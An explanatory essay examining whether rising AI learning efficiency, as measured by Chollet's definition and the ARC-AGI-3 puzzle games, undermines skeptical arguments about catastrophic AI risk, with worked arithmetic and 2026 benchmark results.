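# Rising learning efficiency in AI as a risk signal under efficiency-based theories of intelligence

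## What is an efficiency-based theory of intelligence, and why has it made people doubt AI risk?

An efficiency-based theory of intelligence defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not as the skills it already has. The best-known such theory comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence. Chollet holds that a program can beat every human at Go and still have very little intelligence, because its developers supplied the skill through enormous amounts of training. Some people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have drawn on this view. They reason that if today's systems are skilled but not intelligent, we don't need to worry about them.

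That reasoning depends on AI systems staying poor learners. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tested human on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the Foundation built to test how efficiently a player learns. Anyone who found the theory reassuring when AI failed such tests now has to decide what the theory implies about AI risk.

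### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sets out the theory. It starts from the observation that developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it built-in rules, as when programmers write their own knowledge of chess into a chess program, or by giving it training data. With an unlimited supply of either, they can push performance on one task very high, yet the program may be no better prepared to learn the next one. ARC Prize's introduction to its tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, warns that skill gained this way masks how well the system itself can generalize.

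Chollet therefore proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its skill-acquisition efficiency over some range of tasks instead. This is how much new skill the system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, adjusted for how unfamiliar the tasks are. Chollet also wrote this definition as a formula. A driving test is enough to explain the definition's three technical terms.

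Suppose Ana and Ben both pass a driving test. Priors are what a learner knows or has built in before meeting the task. Ana grew up on a farm and drove tractors at twelve, while Ben had never driven. Experience is the information about the task that a learner receives while learning it. Ana took forty lessons and Ben took ten. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those met in learning. Ana was tested on streets she had practiced on, while Ben had to drive across a strange town in the snow. They hold the same license, and a list of their skills would show no difference between them. Chollet would rate Ben the more intelligent learner, even if Ana were a slightly better driver, because he started with less knowledge, practiced less and passed a test that differed more from his practice.

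The example also shows how easily the comparison goes wrong, since someone who did not know about the tractors would overrate Ana. For a large language model, the equivalent of the tractors is a training set that includes much of what people have ever written, and an outsider can rarely tell which parts of it helped with a given task. The Foundation tries to avoid this problem by building its tests only from what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas that people have at birth or learn very early, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that inside differs from outside. It leaves out words, numbers and cultural symbols.

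Other theories belong to the same family. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence (2007)* includes AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Like Chollet's definition, Wang's includes scarcity, but it has no ratio of skill gained to information used. The same collection includes a shorter definition from Schank: "Intelligence means getting better over time." In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviewed learning efficiency as one of six leading candidates, alongside IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximization, adaptation to an environment and prediction. Chen preferred a version of prediction, so even people looking for a definition that covers both humans and machines don't all choose an efficiency-based one.

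### Definitions by performance

The main rivals are performance-based definitions, which judge a system by what it can do, however it came to do it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the most general one. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into an equation:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

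Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any world a computer program could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, and one whose program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth as much. The agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its weighted rewards over all environments. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition and left practical tests for later.

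Learning does play a part in this, because no agent could memorize its way through every computable world. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with toy agents. Their basic agent tracks which action has brought the best rewards so far. It does badly in a world that rewards alternating between two actions, where an agent that remembers its recent moves does well. Both fail on a playground slide, where climbing brings no immediate reward but sliding down brings a large one a moment later. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better there. In general, the more adaptable agent scores higher.

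The equation makes no deduction for priors or for the computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that an agent's internal workings don't matter to their definition, and they decline to include resource limits, which Wang treats as central. Their position has some merit, since it would be strange to call a machine that did everything well unintelligent because it had had too much training.

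Companies tend to use a cruder performance standard. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize says automating most such work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

These differences produce opposite verdicts on the same machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already amount to AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions it considered, the claim held only under the performance-based one. It did not hold under the skill-acquisition family, and it could not be judged under the economic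 family without data on how much labor AI had replaced. The individual verdicts should not carry much weight, because a single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, and the evidence is now old. The disagreement between the definitions is more useful, because more evidence about what a system can do will not resolve it.

### Four kinds of efficiency

"Efficiency" has several meanings in this debate. Chollet defines it by how much information a learner needs, either as prior knowledge or from what it is shown. He treats efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as further things one might measure. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Gurevich uses the term more loosely for learning from few examples, adapting quickly, carrying knowledge over to new tasks, and using less computing. A system can improve on one of these without improving on another, so it helps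 to distinguish four meanings.

- **Sample efficiency** is skill gained per example or unit of data. A child who can recognize giraffes after seeing one picture has a lot of it.
- **Action efficiency** is how few moves a system needs to solve an environment it has not seen before.
- **Compute efficiency** is performance per unit of computation.
- **Cost efficiency** is performance per dollar, which also changes whenever a supplier changes its prices.

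Compute efficiency can rise without any change in learning. If engineers find a way to train the same model on the same text with half the arithmetic, compute efficiency doubles but sample efficiency stays the same.

Action efficiency needs the most care because the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test measures it. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation (2026) acknowledges that intelligence might involve using less data, time or computation, or taking less risk, and makes the "opinionated decision" to combine all of these into a count of moves. This is reasonable because players get no instructions and can learn the games' rules only by acting, so each move is also a piece of data. A player who tries everything blindly scores badly. Moves can also be counted for both people and machines.

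But the action count leaves out everything an agent does between moves. An agent could make a few exploratory moves, spend an hour writing a simulator of the game, try thousands of plans in it, and then win in twelve moves. It would be very efficient in actions but might be very inefficient in compute. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification (2026)*, a study of coding agents playing ARC-AGI-3, therefore reports tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) separately from the official action score. It gives no dollar figures because the agents ran on subscription accounts that don't bill per use.

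The Foundation has not always distinguished action efficiency from learning efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)*, its report on the previous year's competition, looks forward to comparing human and AI "action efficiency (i.e., learning efficiency)". The two are equivalent only if both players bring similar priors to the game and the amount of computing they use is ignored. Heavy computing might not make a system much less dangerous, though. Trials in the real world are slow and other people can see them, so a system that needs very few has an advantage even if it uses a lot of computing.

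### The skeptical argument

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, answers a common objection that current systems are far from human intelligence, lack fundamental pieces, and may take decades or centuries to close the gap. An efficiency-based theory makes this objection more specific by identifying the ability to learn new things efficiently as a missing piece. In 2024, when language models did badly on the first version of the ARC test, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet. Some listeners concluded that if Chollet was right, work on AI safety was not overwhelmingly valuable, partly because nobody could yet know what real general intelligence would look like. Others shared Chollet's low opinion of language models but were not reassured, because they expected efficient learners to be developed another way.

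Reconstructed in steps, the skeptical argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it has general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills.
3. Current AI systems learn inefficiently.
4. Therefore current AI systems do not threaten catastrophe.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. Whether they are true is another matter, and they need different kinds of support.

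The claim that catastrophe requires general intelligence is most plausible for the extreme case. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by skeptics, ties extinction by a rogue AI to a general superintelligence, one better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Lesser disasters may not require general intelligence. In the 2024 interview, Chollet granted that a system working from memorized patterns might be able to do most of today's jobs if the situations in those jobs did not change. Such a system could presumably also do serious harm, particularly if someone wanted it to. A skeptic can reply that people would resist an AI trying to seize control, and that it would have to learn as it went because their countermeasures would not be in its training data. I find that reply hard to dismiss for takeover, but it does little to address the risk of a criminal who wants help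 with a known recipe.

Defining general intelligence as efficient learning is a choice of meaning, so no experiment can refute it, though it may still be a poor choice. Gurevich accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence (2022)* defends the step from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent" by arguing that a more efficient learner can apply itself to a broader range of skills, so generality comes in degrees and rises with intelligence.

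A bigger problem is that the definition fits poorly with the premise before it. In the Noema essay, superintelligence is defined by performance, as a machine that does nearly everything better than people, while Chollet defines general intelligence as a way of learning. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises, the argument fails. To repair it, a skeptic has to show that no developer could ever build enough skill into a machine in advance to cover an open-ended world, so that any machine able to do nearly everything must also be an efficient learner. Chollet does argue something like this, on the grounds that the world keeps changing and nobody can train a system on the future. He may well be right, but this is a claim about the world that the definition alone does not establish.

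The claim that current AI learns inefficiently is empirical, so it can go from true to false within months without any change in definitions. Chollet allowed in 2019 that deep learning might later turn out to generalize more strongly than it then seemed to. In spring 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still said that the latest reasoning models had limited ability to cover novel domains, and gave this as a key reason not to call them AGI. Bengio replied to the objection in much the same way, saying that fundamental pieces are missing but that a great deal of money and research is going into supplying them.

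If the claim becomes false, the skeptical argument fails, but that would not show that AI is dangerous. The argument's first premise is that general intelligence is necessary for catastrophe, not that it is sufficient. Showing danger would also require showing that efficient learners gain capabilities quickly and across many fields, and that something directs those capabilities toward harm. Skeptics also have other arguments. Mind Matters (2018) reports on an essay in which Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible, partly because people with an IQ of 170 show no sign of achieving more in their fields than people with an IQ of 130. A good score on a learning test would not refute that argument, because it does not depend on how well current AI learns.

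It is unclear whether people who hold efficiency-based theories will accept what their theories imply once AI learns efficiently, or find reasons to resist it. It is also unclear what anyone worried about catastrophe should measure. The skeptics in Noema have already conceded that this second question is fair, since they propose checkpoints along the path to extinction that would serve as red flags if the risk became more pressing.

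## Does the theory itself predict fast and open-ended gains?

Chollet's definition implies that a more intelligent system needs less experience to learn a given skill. The definition does not refer to time, however, so it does not imply that the system's abilities will grow quickly. That conclusion requires several further assumptions, which the formula behind the definition helps to identify.

### The formula

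In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines the intelligence I of a system over a chosen scope of tasks. With some subscripts dropped, the formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

Here T is a task and C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training in the task. For a learner driver, a curriculum would be a particular series of lessons on particular roads. GD stands for generalization difficulty, P for priors and E for experience.

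Chollet measures all three relative to the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of it that would still be missing for someone who had the system's starting knowledge and the best program for the training situations. If 600 bits would be missing, GD is 0.6. Priors (P) are the share that the system's starting state already supplies, so if it supplies 100 bits, P is 0.1. Built-in knowledge can count against a system twice, because it raises P and may also lower GD.

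Chollet defines experience, E, by asking at each step of training how many bits of the solution the new data could supply to the system in its present state. E is the total over all the steps, again divided by the length of the solution. Only information that is both relevant and new to the system counts. A chess program gains no experience of chess from reading cookery books or from rereading an opening manual it has already mastered. Hours and tokens are therefore poor measures of E. E can also be larger than one, because a slow learner may need to see the same information several times before learning it, and Chollet counts it each time. All three quantities are bits divided by bits, so they have no units.

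In the rest of the formula, θ is the skill level that counts as success, ω is the weight the evaluator gives the task, and p is the probability that the system gets a particular curriculum. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the required level, so a system that can learn only from an ideal teacher loses credit. The result is averaged over every task in the scope. Someone has to choose the scope and the task values, and a system can be intelligent over one scope but not another.

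Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because they depend on the same uncomputable program lengths as Legg and Hutter's equation. Gurevich points out that no computable function always stays within a fixed distance of the true length. The length also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can greatly change generalization difficulty (GD). In Gurevich's example, 1 bit out of 100 is missing in one language, so GD is 0.01. In a second language, where every length is a million bits greater, 1,000,001 bits out of 1,000,100 are missing, so GD is almost 1. Gurevich thinks the mathematics can still serve as inspiration, and that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on it. The examples below use illustrative numbers, not measurements of any AI system, to show how the quantities depend on one another.

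### Solving for experience

Take a single task with a single curriculum, and set all the weights to one. The definition shrinks to a fraction, which can be solved for experience:

$$I = \frac{GD}{P + E} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad E = \frac{GD}{I} - P$$

If GD is 0.6 and P is 0.1, a system with an I of 0.1 needs 0.6/0.1 − 0.1 = 5.9 units of experience, so its training must present almost six solutions' worth of relevant information. A system with an I of 1.0 needs only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 units. Half a solution's worth can be enough because the shortest program is used only for measurement, and the learner may pass with a different one. A tenfold rise in intelligence therefore cuts the experience needed nearly twelvefold. The cut is more than tenfold because both systems have the same priors, which cover a larger share of what the efficient learner needs.

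An evaluator calculates a system's I on a task from how much experience it needed, so saying that a higher I means less experience only restates the measurement. The claim becomes a prediction when someone uses I measured on one set of tasks to estimate how much experience the system will need on another. This assumes that learning efficiency carries over from task to task.

Chollet regards intelligence as a general ability, which is why the ARC tests can use puzzles with no practical value. But the formula can't guarantee that efficiency at one kind of task carries over to others. Aguilera Briones raises the possibility that the ARC tests measure aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle rather than general intelligence. A system might master a new grid game in very few moves and still need thousands of examples to learn how to calm an angry customer.

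Learners also need some experience no matter how intelligent they are. No learner can work out a stranger's telephone number by reasoning, and a genius needs to be given as many digits as anyone else. Many jobs involve a lot of this kind of information, such as which valve in a particular factory sticks, or which client must never be called before ten. On tasks made up mostly of such facts, I has an upper limit, and the best possible learner will not be far ahead of an ordinary one.

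### From less experience to fast gains

How quickly a system gains skills depends on how fast experience reaches it as well as on how much it needs. A learner that needs a tenth of the experience but receives it a hundred times more slowly will take ten times as long. To get from Chollet's definition to fast gains across many fields, one has to assume four more things:

- The system receives relevant experience at a high rate.
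- Many copies of it run at once.
- The copies can pass what they learn to one another.
- The system learns efficiently over a broad scope of tasks, including the ones that matter in the world.

The definition doesn't cover the first three, which depend on computers, software and how widely companies deploy the system. Software has obvious advantages over people in these areas. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that people underrate what real AGI would do because they don't picture "billions of human-like intelligences on a server" that can copy and merge everything they learn.

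A second example shows how much the copies matter. Suppose there are 100 skills to learn, each with the same GD and P as before, and every copy receives 0.1 units of relevant experience a day. A system with an I of 0.1 needs 59 days for each skill, and one with an I of 1.0 needs 5. If N copies each work on a different skill and share it when finished, the group gains 0.1 × N/E skills a day. The time until every copy has all 100 skills is as follows.

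| | One instance | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| I = 0.1 | 5,900 days | 59 days |
| I = 1.0 | 500 days | 5 days |

In this example, having many copies contributes more than efficiency does. A hundred poor learners finish in 59 days, far sooner than a single good one. Fast gains therefore don't require efficient learning if experience is plentiful and someone can supply it in parallel. Patel describes AI companies doing something similar in late 2025, paying for large numbers of practice environments to build skills into a model before releasing it. Efficiency multiplies the effect of the copies, and it matters most where experience is scarce.

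### Where dividing the experience fails

In the example, each copy learns a whole skill, which is the easiest way to divide the work. Dividing the experience for one skill among copies is harder. If this worked perfectly, 100 copies with an I of 1.0 would collect the 0.5 units they need in 72 minutes instead of five days.

Copies often encounter the same things, which limits how much faster they can learn together. If a hundred copies each discover that the same door is locked, they have learned one fact between them, and under Chollet's definition, only new information counts. Patel expects the first thousand copies of an AI consultant to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less, and suspects that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If useful experience grew with the square root of that number, for instance, 100 copies would learn ten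 times as fast as one. The skill would still take only half a day, but that is ten times as long as it would take if the copies divided the learning perfectly.

Some lessons also have to be learned in order. *ARC-AGI-3* describes games designed so that later levels require players to combine ideas from earlier ones. A hundred copies that each spend a minute on the first level will never learn what the fifth level requires.

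Research on teams of AI agents gives some idea of how much this matters, although it concerns how well teams perform tasks, not how they learn. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, holding the computing budget equal. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. The researchers attribute this to coordination using up part of the fixed budget and leaving each agent less for reasoning. A learning task with the same step-by-step structure would probably be just as hard to divide, though a group with a growing budget might lose less performance.

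Coordination can become a burden even when the work can be divided. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This is weak evidence about where coordination would limit learning, because total token use rose throughout the range and use per agent doesn't measure the quality of the software.

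The copies may also be unable to pass on what they have learned. In a later essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel describes a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next. No matter how many students add notes, a newcomer could not play well on the first attempt, because playing well requires practice that changes the player.

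In an AI model, the equivalent change is to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One set of weights is easy to copy to a thousand machines, but combining a thousand sets that have each changed differently may be much harder. The essay acknowledges this, though it expects developers to solve the problem eventually. Without a way to merge weights, even the easy case in the table would produce a hundred specialists after five days of learning, and no single system with all hundred skills. A company could still run the specialists side by side, which would be enough for many purposes.

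### What "open-ended" means here

According to ARC Prize, a system that matches human learning efficiency can adapt to problems that it has not seen before and that its developers did not anticipate. The theory predicts open-ended gains in the sense that such a system's skills are not limited to those its developers prepared. Its current skills are therefore a less reliable guide to what it will be able to do later.

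*ARC-AGI-3* described a different kind of system in spring 2026. In its account, reasoning models could automate a field if the underlying model already knew enough about it and the field offered an exact check on whether an answer was right. Someone who accepted this could reasonably guess which skills would arrive next by watching where companies were collecting data and building checks. With an efficient learner, they would also have to ask what it might learn by itself, which depends mainly on what it has access to.

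Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the company Safe Superintelligence, takes this idea further. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that superintelligence should mean a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. He compared it to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows very little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. Such a system would seem unimpressive at release if it were tested only on the skills it already had.

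Efficiency also affects which skills a learner can acquire at all. Suppose a task only ever offers two units of relevant experience. A learner that needs 5.9 will never master it, however long it waits or however many copies study the same material, while a learner that needs 0.5 will. Patel's essay of December 2025 gives an example. A biologist spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answered that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Many skills used at work are like this, useful in only one place and with few examples to learn from. An inefficient learner won't acquire most of them, but an efficient one might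 learn a great many.

Chollet always defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, so "open-ended" here does not mean unlimited. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) use the word in a stronger sense in *A Matter of Time*, a theory of agency in living things. They call a system open-ended only if it can rebuild its own space of possibilities, including how it senses and acts, rather than just adapt within a fixed one. A system could score perfectly on an ARC test, where the designers fix the games and the available moves, without being open-ended in their sense. Chollet's theory supports only the weaker claim that the system could learn many things its developers never taught it.

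### Steady gains and self-improving gains

A system can learn efficiently without becoming more efficient. The single learner with an I of 1.0 takes five days to learn each skill, so it has 20 skills after 100 days and 40 after 200. If its efficiency, its supply of experience and the number of copies all stay the same, it gains skills at a constant rate, though that rate may be high.

Accumulated knowledge can change this a little. What the system has learned and kept becomes part of its priors for related tasks. Suppose this raises P from 0.1 to 0.3 while GD and I stay the same. The efficient learner then needs 0.3 units of experience instead of 0.5, a 40% reduction. The learner with an I of 0.1 needs 5.7 instead of 5.9, a reduction of only about 3%. Under these assumptions, an efficient learner benefits proportionally far more from what it already knows, even though its intelligence has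 not changed. The effect is limited because P can't exceed one and old skills help only with related new ones.

Learning accelerates, however, if each skill the system acquires makes it a better learner. Suppose each skill takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 5 days, the second takes 4.5, and the first 20 take about 44 days, compared with 100 at a constant 5 days each. If this pattern continued forever, the system could learn any number of skills within 50 days, which is absurd. The pattern would have to break down at some point, but the arithmetic doesn't show where.

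In the interview with Sutskever, Patel described two ways an efficient learner might become extremely capable. It might become as good as the best people at AI research and use that skill to improve how it learns. Or its copies might work in every job in the economy at once and pool what they learn, without ever improving the learning method. Patel thought the result would in effect be superintelligent, because people can't merge their minds. Asked whether broad deployment would lead to an intelligence explosion, Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but said its speed was hard to predict, partly because the world is large and different parts move at different speeds.

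Chollet's definition does not by itself support either the pooling story or the self-improvement story. Pooling also requires the copies and the merging described above. Self-improvement requires that the system learn AI research well, that someone let it work on its own successors, and that there be improvements left to find. In his formula, I describes how well a given system learns, and no term describes how I changes over time. ARC Prize calls the ability to acquire skills and reason generally a prerequisite for an intelligence that can accelerate innovation, which is a weaker claim than saying that this ability produces such an intelligence.

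### What the definition leaves out

The definition also has no term for computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, compared systems' cost with their performance and found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. Two systems could need the same experience to learn a skill while one cost a thousand times as much to run. Chollet's formula would score them alike, but a forecaster would have to treat them very differently, because a thousand copies of the cheaper system could run for the price of one copy of the other.

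López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a measure that would distinguish such systems. They divide the improvement in competence by a weighted sum of the data, energy, development and elapsed time it required, and they count only improvement that a system achieves while keeping itself in working order. They designed the measure for biology, and users must choose the weights in advance, so it isn't a ready-made forecasting tool. But anyone predicting how fast a system will gain skills needs to know the energy and time requirements that this measure adds.

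The definition also doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals, as Aguilera Briones observes, so a system that learns only what people ask it to can still have a high I. The ARC-AGI-3 games require players to work out what counts as winning, but the formula doesn't include that requirement.

The theory alone supports only a conditional claim. If a system's learning efficiency rises across a broad scope of tasks, it will need less experience to learn new skills within that scope, including skills that nobody prepared it for, except where the task consists of facts it can't infer. How soon it acquires those skills depends on how much experience it can get, how many copies of it are running and how much it costs to run, none of which the theory covers. This is still a problem for anyone who found the theory reassuring, because its reason for discounting an AI system's existing skills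 becomes a reason to expect new ones once the system learns efficiently.

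## Do AI systems now learn new tasks as efficiently as people?

AI systems now learn one kind of task as efficiently as people. The best models of late 2026 finish the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person who finishes them. The skeptical argument's claim that current AI learns inefficiently is therefore false for those games. Whether it is false more generally depends on what the games measure and how much the models learned during play rather than beforehand.

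### The first two tests

Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019 with the paper that set out his theory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The player has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

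By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although models had grown far larger in between. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this kind of reasoning first let language models adapt to new problems, and models without it still did poorly in March 2026.

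The second version came out in March 2025. It has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning, and an average puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that better learning explains all of this improvement. It believes the leading models had been trained on very similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included the phrase "Green (3)". The puzzles store each color as a number, and 3 is the number for green, but the prompt had never mentioned this code. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful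 reasoning, repeating this over millions of puzzles.

In Chollet's formula, this kind of training increases a learner's priors. Suppose a learner passes a task after 0.5 units of experience, with a GD of 0.6 and a P of 0.1. Its intelligence is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1.0. If earlier practice on similar puzzles had raised P to 0.4 and lowered GD to 0.3, the same performance would give it a score of only 0.3/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.33. An evaluator who didn't know about the practice would overrate the learner's intelligence threefold.

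### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player gets no instructions and sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between the player's turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it.

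The Foundation published 25 of the 135 games and keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public set would help less.

The score for each level compares the number of moves the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

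If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio because otherwise an AI that took twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit. A cap limits how much an AI can gain by beating the baseline on a single level, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all the games.

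The result depends on both how many levels an AI finishes and how many moves it takes, so it is not the share of games won. An AI that finished every level but took 26% more moves than the baseline on each would score about 63%. An AI that played as well as the baseline but got stuck partway through many of the games might get the same score.

To set the baseline, the Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten on each game. They got no instructions and only one attempt at each game. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but most attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games, which total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another.

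At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. In April 2026 the Foundation changed it to the median player among those who completed the level. It had found a level where players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline partly rewarded luck. The median is easier to beat than the second-best player, but still harder to beat than an average tester, because it excludes people who failed the level. On some levels it must also be based on very few people.

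### From below 1% to 100%

Scores on the semi-private games rose as follows. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the provider adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
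| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The earlier models often understood part of a game. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 worked out a reflection rule in one game by the fifth frame. It did well on early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. Seven weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next Opus model had finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that it played four of the five at or above human level.

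By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%. Cheaper models were far behind. On the ARC Prize list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8%, although they solve 78% and 61% of the second version's puzzles. Some of that gap may come from differences in the harness, since the list doesn't show which one each model used.

### How Astra played

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares the model with people. With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that average, Astra would finish a level with a 40-move baseline in about 19 moves.

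Astra wrote notes to itself as it played, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan for a game with sliding mechanisms read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identified a mechanism by its color. Other notes recorded where the controls were, which way the player was facing and what was left to do. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, but the Foundation found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

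Astra got further when the Foundation's staff let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so the Foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

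Frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to grasp its mechanics, and once they grasp them they usually play about as efficiently as people. This may help explain why scores rose so steeply, since a small improvement in understanding can turn a failed game into an efficient win. The Foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it could solve, and brute-force systems do. One such system won a trial competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It explored as much as it could, using a small neural network to predict which moves would change the screen.

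However, the move count includes both the moves a player spends working out the rules and the moves spent carrying out a plan. A model that calculates the shortest route through a maze can use fewer moves than a person who understands the maze but wanders, even if the model learned it no faster. Astra's 51.7% saving therefore doesn't mean that it needed 51.7% less experience. The Foundation also estimates how few moves each game would take someone who already knew its rules. Subtracting that number from both players' totals would better estimate how many moves each spent on learning.

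### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and what information it carries from one step to the next. The Foundation at first refused to count results from specially built harnesses, because people can put their own knowledge of the games into them. Its early tests supported this concern. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

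In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test set-up handicapped its models by deleting their private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

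The Decoder reported the Foundation's reply that a common set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Since September, the Foundation has published both kinds of result. The standard harness still deletes private reasoning, but it lets the model choose notes to carry forward. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

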